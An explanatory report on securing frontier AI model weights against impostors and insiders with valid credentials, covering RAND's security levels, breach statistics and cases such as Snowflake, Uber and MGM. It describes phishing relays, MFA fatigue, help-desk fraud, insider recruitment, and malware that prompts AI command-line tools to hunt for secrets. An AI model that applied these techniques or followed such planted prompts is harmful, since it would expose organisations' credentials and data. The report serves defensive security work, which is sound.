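# Protecting frontier model weights from attackers who hold valid credentials

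## What are model weights, and who can reach them?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. A neural network turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. Training adjusts them gradually until the outputs are good. The weights are then stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model. Weight security means keeping the files away from people who have no right to them. It matters most for frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their day.

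A thief can reach the weight files by exploiting a software flaw or by logging in with a credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof of identity. A thief who logs in may be an impostor, meaning an outsider who uses credentials the company issued to someone else, or an authorized insider, meaning an employee or contractor who misuses access the company properly granted. In both cases, the systems work as designed until exfiltration, when the data leaves the company's control.

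### A large file, but still a file

Developers of closed models rarely publish the size of their weights. The research organization RAND (2024) cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights took up terabytes. Sizes are better known for models with public weights. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers), and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists the download as 1.56 terabytes. The size depends on how precisely the file records each number. For the successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per number and about 1.4 at 4 bits. RAND advises defenders to assume the 4-bit size, because models still perform decently at that precision and a thief can round the numbers off before moving them.

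How easily an attacker can take 1.5 terabytes depends on the method. The data fits on one portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many homes now have, would carry it in about three and a half hours if nothing slowed the transfer. But it is far too much to memorize or read out over the telephone, and RAND considers the size of frontier models an advantage for defenders.

Research know-how is harder to contain than weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that a valuable training technique can leak in a casual conversation, whereas a company can gather weights onto a few servers and guard those. They add that weights are so attractive because the file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability", with no further research needed.

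### Running a model is different from having it

Most users of a closed model never touch its weights. They send text to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), and text comes back. The developer can log each request, refuse some, limit the rate and close the account. Somebody who steals a customer's API access can run the model at the customer's expense, but only until the developer notices, and the weights stay where they were. (An attacker can also try to reconstruct or imitate a model by querying it many times. RAND lists this among its 38 ways of stealing weights, though the experts it consulted were very unsure how feasible the AI-specific attacks are. It requires no access to internal systems.)

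Copying the weights removes all of those controls at once. Nevo, who led the RAND study, explains why in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. Monitoring the API no longer helps because the thief runs the model on other machines, and a short period of further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove the refusals trained into the model.

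The thief still needs suitable hardware, people who understand machine learning, and the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into. A consumer graphics card will not run a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. Nevo calls these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with the cost of producing the weights. RAND's figures for models of GPT-4's generation support this. Training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) cost less than half a cent.

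The owner cannot undo the theft either. A company can cancel a stolen password, but it cannot reach a file on somebody else's disk, and because copying leaves the original in place, it may not even know about the theft. Nevo grants that a stolen model loses some competitive value once better ones appear. However, a newer model elsewhere does not stop someone from using the stolen one to do something terrible.

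### Credentials and permissions

Authentication verifies that users are who they claim to be, and authorization determines what they may then do. When a researcher logs in, the system authenticates her. When she tries to open a folder, the storage system checks whether her account may read it, which is authorization. An impostor gets past authentication by deceit, whereas an authorized insider passes both checks legitimately before doing any damage.

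Least privilege is the principle that each account should hold only the permissions its work requires. It limits what an impostor or an insider can reach through any single account. RAND's lowest security level includes a basic form of it, with a small number of standard roles such as engineering or human resources.

Credentials come in several kinds, and they differ a good deal in how easily a second person can use them:

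- A password is a secret that the user types. Anyone who learns it can type it too.
- A one-time code is a short number, valid for one login or for a minute or so, which arrives by text message or from an app on the user's phone. Systems usually ask for it after the password. Requiring two different kinds of proof in this way is multifactor authentication.
- A security key is a small device, often on a keyring, containing a hardware-bound key: a secret that the chip uses to answer a login request but never releases. Many phones and laptops have a chip that does the same job. The common standard is FIDO (Fast Identity Online).
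- A session token is the data that a system issues after login so that the user need not log in again. It usually sits in the browser or on the laptop's disk, and a stolen copy can often be used on another machine.
- An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with its requests. There is normally no second factor, and many keys have no expiry date.
- A service account is an identity that belongs to a program. Strictly speaking it is the account's key or token that is the credential, but people tend to use the one term for both.
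- A badge opens doors, including, for a few people, the door of the server room.

### From the laptop to the weights

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes the components that control a researcher's access to the weights of an unreleased model. OpenAI said at the time that the design would change. The paper lists the components but not the steps of a login, so the order below and some of the credentials are based on how such systems usually work.

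1. The laptop. The researcher enters the office with a badge and unlocks a company laptop with a password or a fingerprint. So far she has opened only the laptop.
2. The identity provider. This is the central service that checks logins and vouches for users to the organization's other systems. OpenAI uses Microsoft's Entra ID. The researcher presents a password and a second factor, or a security key. The service also considers whether the login looks unusual. If satisfied, it issues a session token.
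3. The private network. A virtual private network (VPN) carries her traffic through an encrypted tunnel into the research environment. It typically checks the token, and often a certificate stored on the laptop as well.
4. The cluster. This is the large group of machines on which models train. OpenAI manages its workloads with Kubernetes, a program that assigns jobs to machines. Kubernetes takes the researcher's identity from her token and looks up her role, which determines what she may start or inspect.
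5. The grant. An ordinary role does not open the storage that holds weights. At OpenAI she must apply through an internal service called AccessManager, and more than one person must approve. This is multi-party authorization. The grant expires after a set period unless she renews it. She presents no new credential here; what changes is the list of things her account may do.
6. The weight store. The storage connects to OpenAI's environment by private links, which reduce its exposure to the internet. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, checks her token and her grant before it lets her read. Where the files are encrypted, a key management system makes a further check before it releases the decryption key.

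The researcher fully proves who she is only once, at the identity provider. In a typical setup, the later systems in the chain mostly rely on what that provider issued, so an impostor with a live session token may be able to skip the login and begin at the VPN. The approval in the fifth step attaches to her account, so anyone who controls the account can use that approval until it expires. RAND's second security level would interrupt such an impostor by requiring a hardware security key for every sensitive action, or at least for any action more than about 60 seconds after the last such check. An attacker who can read the weights still has to get them out of the network. OpenAI's network, for example, blocks outgoing traffic except to approved destinations.

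Someone can also reach the weights through a service account, without a human login. A training run has to load the weights, so the service account it runs under must have permission to read them. Anyone who can change the program or its settings can in effect use that permission, and counting only the people with read permission on the weight store would miss them. This is why RAND's definition of a sensitive interaction covers direct access to the weight files, code that can access the weights, and configuration files that affect security. OpenAI limits who can trigger the automated systems that build and update its infrastructure, because those systems can access secrets.

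### Who needs to read the files?

Most jobs at an AI company require running a model but not reading its weights. Product engineers, testers who measure what a model can do, and employees who use it for their own work all send inputs and look at outputs. Even fine-tuning, which changes the weights, does not in principle require the researcher to see them. RAND argues that restricted software interfaces could serve most of these uses without exposing anything a person could copy.

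Some work is harder to do without direct access to the weights. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model, examine its internals directly, as do engineers looking for faults. RAND notes that popular software for both purposes gives full access to the weights. It is unclear whether the work requires that access or has come to rely on it because the tools are convenient. Setting up a new data center or duplicating a production model does require full access, since somebody has to copy the entire file. On-premises deployment does too, because the developer deliberately provides a copy for another organization to run on its own machines. Administrators of the storage and identity systems may not need the weights at all, but they can often grant themselves permission to read them.

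RAND proposes limits on how many people can access the weights at its third security level. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights in a setting that restricts how much data comes out, up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

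Nevo argues for keeping the number of people who can read the weights small. Suppose a chief executive is 98% confident that each of 50 employees with full access won't leak the weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. With 20 employees, the chance of a leak falls to about a third. The result depends heavily on the starting figure. At 99.9% confidence, 50 readers give a risk of only about 5%. The 98% is Nevo's illustration of how well an executive can know the staff, not a measured rate of theft. Whatever the figure, risk grows with each additional reader, and trust in each individual is a poor guide to the safety of the group.

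### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

How much protection model weights need depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which the table condenses. They use the same scale but write WSL for the levels as applied to weights.

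| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise; several days; up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person; several weeks; up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million. Or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
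| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies | 100 specialists; a year; up to $10 million; state resources |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge; years of work; up to $1 billion |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, but the claims about protection are more tentative at higher levels. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. The lists of measures are based on published material and interviews with 32 experts, not on test attacks against systems at each level. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed much more deeply about SL4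 and SL5.

For attackers with valid credentials, the important boundary is between SL2 and SL3. SL2 requires hardware security keys to guard against impostors, but its threat model excludes insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 covers both insiders and criminal syndicates because RAND judged that robust defense against either takes a comparable investment.

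## How does the threat model change when the thief can log in?

A threat model is a defender's description of who might attack, what they can do and what they want. Much ordinary security advice is meant to stop an outsider who has to break in. A thief with a working login can simply sign in, so several familiar defenses don't apply.

Suppose two thieves want the same weight file. One exploits a flaw in the company's software, and the other has a working login. The table outlines how each theft would typically go.

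| Stage | Theft by software exploit | Theft by valid login | Defense the login leaves idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Find a server with an unfixed flaw, or buy knowledge of a flaw nobody has reported | Trick an employee out of a credential, guess one or find one. An insider already has one | Patching |
| Entry | Send the server input that makes it run the attacker's commands | Log in through the usual page | Perimeter filtering |
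| Staying in | Install a program that keeps a connection open | Stay logged in, or log in again tomorrow | Malware detection |
| Reaching the weights | Get around the permission check and find the decryption key | Open the file, if the account has permission | Encryption of stored files |
| Removal | Move a terabyte or more out of the network | The same | None |

Patching fixes known software flaws, but logging in with valid credentials doesn't exploit one. A firewall blocks unauthorized traffic, but it has to let employees in. Malware detection only works if the attacker runs a hostile program. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but the key management system will release the key to any account with the right permission.

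*Valid Accounts* (2017, last revised May 2026), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, notes that intruders who have credentials may avoid malware to make themselves harder to detect. The entry's eight countermeasures do not include patching or antivirus software. Most concern the login itself: multifactor authentication, better password rules, blocking logins from unapproved devices or locations, and training users to reject login prompts they did not trigger. The others include regularly auditing powerful accounts and removing accounts nobody needs.

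Attackers often combine software exploits with stolen credentials. An attacker may exploit a flaw on an employee's home computer, record what the employee types, and then use the password to log in to the company, as happened to the password-manager company LastPass. Patching the flaw would have helped before the attacker got the password. After that, the remaining defenses are limits on what the account can do, checks for abnormal behavior, and the difficulty of moving a very large file, which attackers who rely only on exploits also face.

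Logging in can also be much cheaper than exploiting a software flaw. RAND puts the market price of a single unreported flaw at between $10,000 and $2.5 million. It also cites a phishing service that rents for $400 a month and can get past common forms of multifactor authentication. Phishing uses fake messages or login pages to collect credentials. The monthly rent is well within the $10,000 budget of an OC2 attacker, the kind SL2 should stop.

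### RAND's list of routes to the weights

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts: six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry, fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The team sorted 38 attack vectors, or routes that bring an attacker closer to the weights, into nine categories. It included a vector if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

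The experts then rated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed in a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 defenses. Most experts rated fewer than half of the vectors. RAND describes the results as a rough center of expert opinion rather than a mathematical average. The list is therefore a good guide to the possible attack routes, but it provides little evidence of how often attackers use them.

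RAND lists four vectors under "compromising existing credentials." The first is social engineering, usually phishing, in which attackers manipulate people into giving access away. The second is guessing passwords. RAND cites a finding that 54% of all passwords are among the ten million most common. The third is finding exposed credentials. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, about 5.5 of every 1,000 saved changes contain an unprotected secret such as a password or API key. The fourth is using an initial foothold to collect more credentials, as in the LastPass case.

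RAND's team was particularly worried about break-glass accounts, which bypass the normal controls in an emergency. Experts told them that even in systems with several layers of defense, some people in operations or legal departments may be able to access every encryption key. Some of these people are not technical, which makes them easier targets than the engineers.

Recruiting or coercing employees falls under another category, "human intelligence". The experts' estimates of how feasible these attacks are varied widely, whereas they differed relatively little over credential attacks. They still generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort. These findings are compatible, since an expert can be confident that insiders are dangerous without knowing how often a bribe would work. But only two of the 32 experts specialized in insider threats, and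 the consensus could not be checked against past weight thefts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, so evidence about how insiders steal has to come mostly from other fields.

### Three attackers with the same login

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research program on hidden sabotage of AI models, contrasts outsiders, who must get past a company's perimeter, with insiders, who start with legitimate credentials and familiarity with the systems. An impostor starts with the credentials but not the familiarity. Insiders also differ in whether they act alone or for someone else.

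An impostor using an employee's credentials can do whatever the account can do, even from another country. If one employee doesn't fall for the trick, the impostor can try hundreds more. However, an impostor usually has to explore to find the weights, and is likely to behave differently from the account's owner. The detection methods in MITRE ATT&CK's entry rely largely on such differences. They flag logins at odd hours, logins from two distant places in too short a time, repeated failures at the second factor, and people using accounts meant for programs. The owner may also notice something, unless they have left the company, which is why intruders like inactive accounts. An impostor can't copy a hardware-bound key, though one who controls the employee's laptop may not need to. The access lasts only until the company discovers the intrusion and cancels the credentials.

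An authorized insider acting alone passes every identity check because the identity is genuine. A chapter from the *CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, hosted on InformIT, describes people who stole intellectual property from their employers. They took information they already had permission to use, generally what they handled in their normal jobs, and they usually did it at work during business hours. None of the warning signs in the previous paragraph would appear, but the timing can still be a clue. The Software Engineering Institute (2012), which runs the CERT program, found that many such thieves acted within 30 days of leaving their jobs.

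Insiders can also carry the weights out of the building. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner et al., 2019) studied 83 people convicted of removing material from the US Department of Defense without authorization. They most often carried it out of a secure building, usually in something ordinary like a bag or briefcase. Money was the most common motive, followed by ideology. The sample includes only people who were caught, and some of what they took was on paper, so it may not predict how an AI researcher would steal a file. But the study also mentions Harold Martin III, a contractor whom the US government accused of taking 50 terabytes over two decades, about thirty times the size of Kimi K3's weights.

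A lone insider has only one account's permissions, no team of hackers, and perhaps nowhere to run a frontier model. The company also knows the insider's name and address, so the threat of prosecution is some deterrent.

The third attacker is an insider whom a state has bribed, coerced or placed in the company. RAND's human-intelligence category fits here, and three of its five vectors target individuals. A recruiter can pay or persuade an employee, threaten the employee or their family, or train someone in advance to win a sensitive job. AI companies tend to look for similar things in candidates, so a state can prepare an agent before choosing a target company.

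The recruiter doesn't have to admit to working for a foreign government, which RAND stresses makes recruitment easier and safer than most people assume. An employee who thinks AI is moving too fast might be approached by someone posing as a campaigner for slowing it down, and one who thinks the company is too secretive by someone posing as an advocate of openness. Another may be paid to try out a "demo product" and never realize that the money is a bribe. The recruiter can also extort an employee by asking them to copy one harmless file as a small favor, then telling them that this was a serious offense and threatening to report it.

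RAND's two remaining vectors target the company as a whole. An investor can push it into a partnership that gives outsiders legitimate access, or the executives who would normally enforce the controls can knowingly agree to set them aside and hand material over.

State backing removes most of the lone insider's handicaps. The state can supply money, unreported software flaws, coaching on how to avoid detection, and computers to run the stolen model. It can't directly change what the recruit's account may do, so limits on that account still matter, at least until the recruit finds a way around them. States aren't the only recruiters. TrendAI's *What Cybercriminals Look for in Corporate Insiders* describes brokers who offer employees fixed payments, profit-sharing and referral bonuses, and predicts growing demand for staff at AI companies. TrendAI sells security products, which is a reason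 for some caution about its forecast, but the paper does suggest that acting alone and working for a state are two ends of a range.

It is unclear whether a private company can screen out state-backed insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, lists this as an open question and says government involvement may be necessary.

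### Why SL2 leaves insiders out

RAND leaves insiders to SL3 because of what it costs to stop them, not because they are unlikely to attack a company at SL2.

SL2 is mostly standard good practice, done thoroughly. It restricts access to relevant employees, but those include the full development team, and researchers may copy the weights to another server as long as the copy gets the same protection. A company could give everyone a hardware key, meet every SL2 requirement, and still lose the weights to any member of that team. Preventing this means changing how the team works. SL3 allows direct read access only on an isolated network, where nobody can bring storage devices in or out. It also requires background checks on all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems.

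RAND argues that reducing insider risk "simultaneously reduces the risk from attackers who can masquerade as insiders." This seems right for controls that limit what an account can do. If no account can copy the whole file, it hardly matters who is using the account. The same goes for cutting the number of people with access, since each removal leaves one less account for an impostor to steal or its owner to abuse.

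The argument fails for controls that act on the person. A background check on an employee does not screen a stranger who later steals that employee's session token. Under SL3, the company also tells staff that it monitors their use of the weights and will prosecute tampering, which may deter an employee but would do little to deter a criminal in another country. The company also trains staff to report suspicious behavior by colleagues, but an impostor has no colleagues who could notice it.

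Protections against impostors do very little to limit insiders. Of the eight countermeasures in MITRE ATT&CK's entry, only auditing powerful accounts and removing unneeded ones would clearly limit an employee who misuses a legitimate login. The rest make it harder to impersonate a user, which an insider doesn't need to do.

Some controls work against both insiders and impostors, but not equally well. SL3 includes honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert when anyone opens it. An impostor searching an unfamiliar network might well open the decoy, whereas a researcher who uses the real file every day has no reason to. Many of RAND's experts doubt that honeypots work at all. When an action needs a second person's approval, an insider can ask a colleague who trusts them, while an impostor has to ask under somebody else's name.

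RAND says the measures needed against the various OC3 attackers are "partially but not fully overlapping", so it includes all of them in SL3. Roughly speaking, the measures that restrict access protect against both insiders and impostors, but a company that implemented only the personnel measures would get little protection from impostors.

The insiders SL3 covers are also limited to people like disgruntled employees, who have significant access but few resources. An insider working for an intelligence agency has the agency's resources too, which would seem to make the operation OC4 or higher on RAND's scale. SL4 therefore adds an advanced insider threat program and occasional tests of employees' integrity.

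### Counting the people with access

Cutting the number of people with access helps against all three attackers. Nevo's calculation, described earlier, was about employees who decide to leak. The same arithmetic works if "compromise" covers every way an account could end up serving a thief, including phishing, bribery and a change of heart. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of compromise in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.5%, which is an illustrative figure and not a measured rate, the results are:

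| People with access | Chance of at least one compromise in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.3% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 10 | 4.9% |

The company should plan as if somebody is already compromised when a thousand people have access, but with ten it can reasonably hope that nobody is. That risk grows over time, and ten people over five years carry the same 22% risk as fifty people over one. After a compromise, the thief still has to get the file out, so the table shows how often the company would be relying on its remaining defenses.

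The number of people with access is worth knowing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers give regulators approximate counts of employees and contractors at each level of access, including access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that compromises are independent. One phishing campaign can reach everyone in the same week, and one round of layoffs can embitter a whole team. Suppose each person's risk is only 0.1% in nine years out of ten, but 4.1% in the tenth. The average is still 0.5%. For fifty people, the chance of at least one compromise in a year falls from 22% to about 13%, so assuming independence overstates that risk. But the chance of two or more in the same year rises from 2.6% to about 6%, which matters a great deal for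 any control that relies on a second person being honest and in control of their own account.

The formula also assigns everyone the same risk. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, notes that senior leaders can often override security controls and justify unusual access. Removing forty junior researchers from the list while leaving every executive and administrator on it would therefore improve the formula's result more than it would improve security.

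A capable attacker will also choose which employees to target. If only ten people can reach the weights, a state that wants them will concentrate on those ten, so each person's risk rises as the list gets shorter. A rise from 0.5% to 2.5% a year would bring the total annual risk back to 22%, canceling the benefit of cutting from fifty people to ten. It is hard to say whether the increase would be that large, and it would probably be much smaller against criminals who phish whoever they can find. RAND seems to expect some targeting of this kind at SL5, the top of its scale, where its list includes personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive materials.

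## How do intrusions with valid credentials succeed?

Impostors get valid credentials by tricking people, infecting computers with saved logins, and finding keys left in files. Little of this takes rare skill. It is harder to say how common it is compared with exploiting software flaws, because the main sources count different things.

### How often do intruders start by logging in?

The largest recent count is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Its cases come from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensics firms. *M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

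ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, analyzed 4,875 incidents, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* reports the results. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* gives figures only for the EU's own institutions and agencies. IT Brief Australia's *Identity attacks dominate Expel's 2026 threat report* (2026) reports figures from Expel, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks.

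| Source | What the figures are a share of | Exploited flaws | Stolen credentials and deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 19,905 breaches, November 2024 to October 2025, leaving out errors and misuse by staff | 31% | Phishing 16%, stolen credentials 13%, pretexting 6% |
| Mandiant, all cases | Investigations in 2025 that identified the first step | 32% | Voice phishing 11%, stolen credentials 9%, email phishing 6% |
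| Mandiant, cloud cases | Investigations of cloud compromises in 2025 | 6% | Voice phishing 23%, stolen credentials 16%, email phishing 15% |
| ENISA, in Infosecurity Magazine | Intrusions observed from July 2024 to June 2025 | 21% | Phishing 60% |
| CERT-EU | Nine significant incidents in 2025 | 7 of 9 | At most 2 of 9 |
| Expel, in IT Brief Australia | Incidents Expel handled in 2025 | Not separated | Identity was the main target in 68.6% |

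Exploited flaws rank first in Verizon's data, Mandiant's overall figures and CERT-EU's figures, while deception or identity attacks rank first in the other three rows. Exploits have topped Mandiant's list for six years in a row, but they overtook stolen credentials in Verizon's data only in the 2026 edition.

Much of the disagreement arises because some figures count only the first step of a breach. Verizon found that 13% of breaches began with a stolen credential, but 39% involved credential abuse at some stage, more than any other method it tracks. If an intruder exploits a flaw in a VPN appliance, collects passwords there and uses them to log in to other systems, the breach counts as an exploit under the first measure and as credential abuse under the second.

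The categories also overlap. Verizon now tracks pretexting, in which the attacker deceives someone in a live conversation, as a separate first step. Without that change, stolen credentials would have been at 16%, down from 22% the year before. Mandiant typically uses "stolen credentials" for cases where the first sign of trouble was the intruder logging in. If investigators know that a caller talked an employee out of the password, Mandiant counts the case as voice phishing. Verizon's three categories add up to 35%, slightly more than exploits, but that is an upper limit because some phishing delivers malware instead of collecting logins, and one breach can count under two categories.

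Some sources count attacks that failed. Controls such as multifactor authentication immediately stopped 52.3% of the identity attacks Expel saw that used legitimate credentials. Expel still counts the failed attacks as incidents, whereas Verizon counts a breach only when data has reached someone unauthorized.

How attackers get in also depends on the system they target. The attackers in CERT-EU's data mostly went after firewalls, VPN appliances and network management products, which face the internet and need patching. In a cloud service the provider does most of the patching, so customers have fewer flaws to leave unpatched, and the login becomes the obvious way in. That probably explains most of the gap between Mandiant's two rows.

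Verizon also now collects more data in bulk on large extortion campaigns. Attackers can use one flaw in a popular product to hit hundreds of victims at once, whereas they usually have to deceive employees one company at a time. Part of the rise in exploits, from 20% to 31% in a year, may therefore come from a few big campaigns and better records of them.

We can learn little about authorized insiders from these figures. Verizon's breakdown excludes misuse by staff. Mandiant attributes 6% of its cases overall and 14% of its cloud cases to insiders, but most of the insiders in the overall figure were North Koreans who had obtained remote jobs under false pretenses. Mandiant also found criminals bribing employees and contractors for their corporate credentials. These cases don't fit neatly into the usual division between insiders and impostors, because an impostor uses the login with an insider's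 help.

Mandiant's cloud row is probably the closest match for model weights, since developers commonly keep weights in cloud storage. The match is loose because the row also includes intrusions into other targets, such as mailboxes and customer databases.

### Logins relayed through a fake page

A one-time code stops a thief who has only the password. A relay gets around it by using the code before it expires. The attacker builds a copy of the company's login page that passes whatever the employee types straight to the real one. The employee enters a password, the real service asks for a code, and the fake page asks the employee for the same code and forwards it. The real service then issues a session token to the machine that completed the login, which is the attacker's. The code is worthless a minute later, but the session may last for hours or days. (A security key resists this because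 its answer is valid only for the web address that asked for it.)

Google's threat analysts described a wave of such attacks in January 2026. Callers posing as IT staff told employees that the company was updating its multifactor settings, and sent them to fake login pages with the company's branding. The callers used the captured passwords and codes to log in to the company's identity provider and register their own device as a second factor. They then copied data from cloud applications, and extortion demands followed under the name ShinyHunters. The companies had multifactor authentication, but it relied on something an employee could read out or type in for a stranger. New sessions could also add a new device, so one successful call could give the attackers lasting access.

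Another version uses the genuine login page. Devices without a convenient keyboard, such as televisions, display a short device code that the user types into the login page on a phone or laptop. The service then logs the device in. An attacker can start such a login, send the code to an employee under some pretext, and receive the session when the employee enters it. PwC's *Annual Threat Dynamics 2026* (2026) describes a suspected Russia-based group that targeted device codes in October 2025. The group used email accounts it had taken over to write to people in government, defense, education and charities, and directed them to an imitation of Microsoft's OneDrive. The campaign did not use malware or exploit a flaw.

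### Malware that collects saved logins

An infostealer is a program that copies the passwords and session tokens saved on a computer and sends them to an attacker. People often install one with pirated or fake software at home, where their employer's security team can't see it. Some criminals sell the stolen credentials in bulk. Others, known as initial access brokers, sell working access to a particular company. Verizon found typical asking prices of about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's, which even the second-weakest attacker on RAND's scale could afford several times over.

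Credential leaks are routine. In Verizon's data, the median large organization had around 20 in a year, and the median small one had seven. Verizon also found that, among ransomware victims with a known leak, half had one in the 95 days before the attackers publicized the attack. This is weaker evidence that leaks lead to attacks than it appears, because an organization with 20 leaks a year would have about five in any 95-day period, whether or not an attack followed.

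The theft of data from customers of Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse, is a clearer case. In 2024 a criminal group logged in to customers' accounts with passwords that infostealers had collected, some of them years earlier. Snowflake's own systems worked as designed, but the compromised accounts didn't require a second factor, many of their passwords hadn't been changed since they leaked, and the customers hadn't restricted logins to known networks. Investigators notified about 165 organizations that they might be affected. AT&T lost records of calls and texts for nearly all of its mobile customers over about six months of 2022, and the thieves advertised 1.3 terabytes of data from Ticketmaster. Customers seem to have learned from this. In a later snapshot, Verizon found an administrator account without multifactor authentication at 14% of organizations using Snowflake, compared with 37%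 on general-purpose cloud platforms.

A second factor would have stopped those logins, but it doesn't help when malware takes a session token, because the user has already passed the check. In December 2022, malware on the laptop of an engineer at CircleCI, which builds and tests other companies' software, copied a session token from a login that had included a second factor. The company's antivirus software didn't detect the malware. The intruder used the token from another location and, because the engineer's job included creating access tokens for live systems, was soon able to read customers' stored keys and passwords. CircleCI had encrypted that data, but the intruder took the encryption keys from the memory of a running program, which had to hold them to work. Model weights have a similar weakness, since a machine running the model must at some point have them in usable form.

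Tokens can also leak without any malware on the user's machine. Okta, which runs identity providers for other companies, asks customers who report a fault to upload a recording of their browser's traffic, which can contain a live session token. In autumn 2023 an intruder got into Okta's support system and opened files belonging to 134 customers. Tokens from those files worked from the intruder's own computer, and the intruder used them to hijack the sessions of five customers. The intruder had entered the support system through a service account whose password an employee had saved to a personal Google profile while using a company laptop. According to Okta, the most likely source of the password was a compromise of the employee's personal Google account or personal device. Okta afterwards let customers tie administrators' sessions to a network location, and blocked personal Google profiles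 on its own laptops.

### Repeated prompts and help-desk resets

Many companies use an app that asks the employee to approve each login with a tap. An attacker who has the password can trigger that request again and again. Most people refuse, but the attacker gets in if someone approves a single request by mistake or out of exasperation.

In September 2022, an attacker took over an Uber contractor's account. According to Uber, the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The contractor rejected several login approval requests but eventually accepted one. The attacker claimed to have encouraged this by messaging the contractor as Uber's IT department, and to have found an administrator's password in a script on a shared drive. Uber confirmed that the attacker reached other employees' accounts and gained higher privileges,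 then downloaded internal messages and some invoice data. The account had a second factor, but the contractor could only approve or deny each request and had little means of telling a real login from a false one. A common remedy is to make the user type in a number shown on the login screen. This prevents users from approving requests without looking, but an attacker can still call the user and read the number out.

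If the employee won't cooperate, the attacker can try the help desk instead. Every company needs a procedure for people who lose their phones, and it has to work for someone who can't log in. The attacker calls as the employee, supplies a few personal details, and asks for a new password or a new second factor. Mandiant says UNC3944, a criminal group that overlaps with the one often called Scattered Spider, approached help desks this way.

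The best-known victim is MGM Resorts, which was attacked in September 2023. By most accounts, the intruders found an employee's details online and persuaded the help desk to reset that person's access, although MGM hasn't published a full account. They took customers' personal data, including some driver's license and Social Security numbers, and disrupted hotels and casinos for days. MGM put the cost at about $100 million. The recovery procedure let someone replace the normal login, however strong it was, after just a conversation. This is considerably harder if the help desk calls back on a known number or asks the employee's manager to confirm by video.

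Attackers also pose as the help desk. In a common pattern described by Verizon, they sign an employee up for so much junk mail that it looks like an emergency, then offer help over Microsoft Teams and ask to share the employee's screen. They then work on the employee's own device, using remote-access tools the company has approved. They hardly need to steal a credential, because the employee has already logged in.

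It isn't clear how much better phone calls work than email. In simulated attacks, Verizon found a median success rate of about 2% for calls and text messages, against 1.4% for email. But the figure for calls and texts is based on 35 campaigns, compared with 8,395 for email.

### Secrets in code and forgotten accounts

The easiest place to put a program's credential is in the code or in a settings file beside it. Anyone who can read either can use the credential, and the program's owner may not notice.

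Mandiant investigated a case in which attackers tampered with software distributed through npm, a public library of JavaScript code, which caused developers' machines to install a credential stealer called QUIETVAULT. The program looked for AI command-line tools on the machine and, if it found one, gave it a ready-made prompt to search for configuration files. It then tried to collect GitHub and npm tokens and copied any it found to a public page on GitHub. Malware detection might have caught the program, but the tokens were worth stealing only because any program running as the developer could read the files that held them, and because they worked elsewhere. According to Verizon, another npm attack in September 2025 used a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud to compromise more than 500 packages and steal the same kinds of credential.

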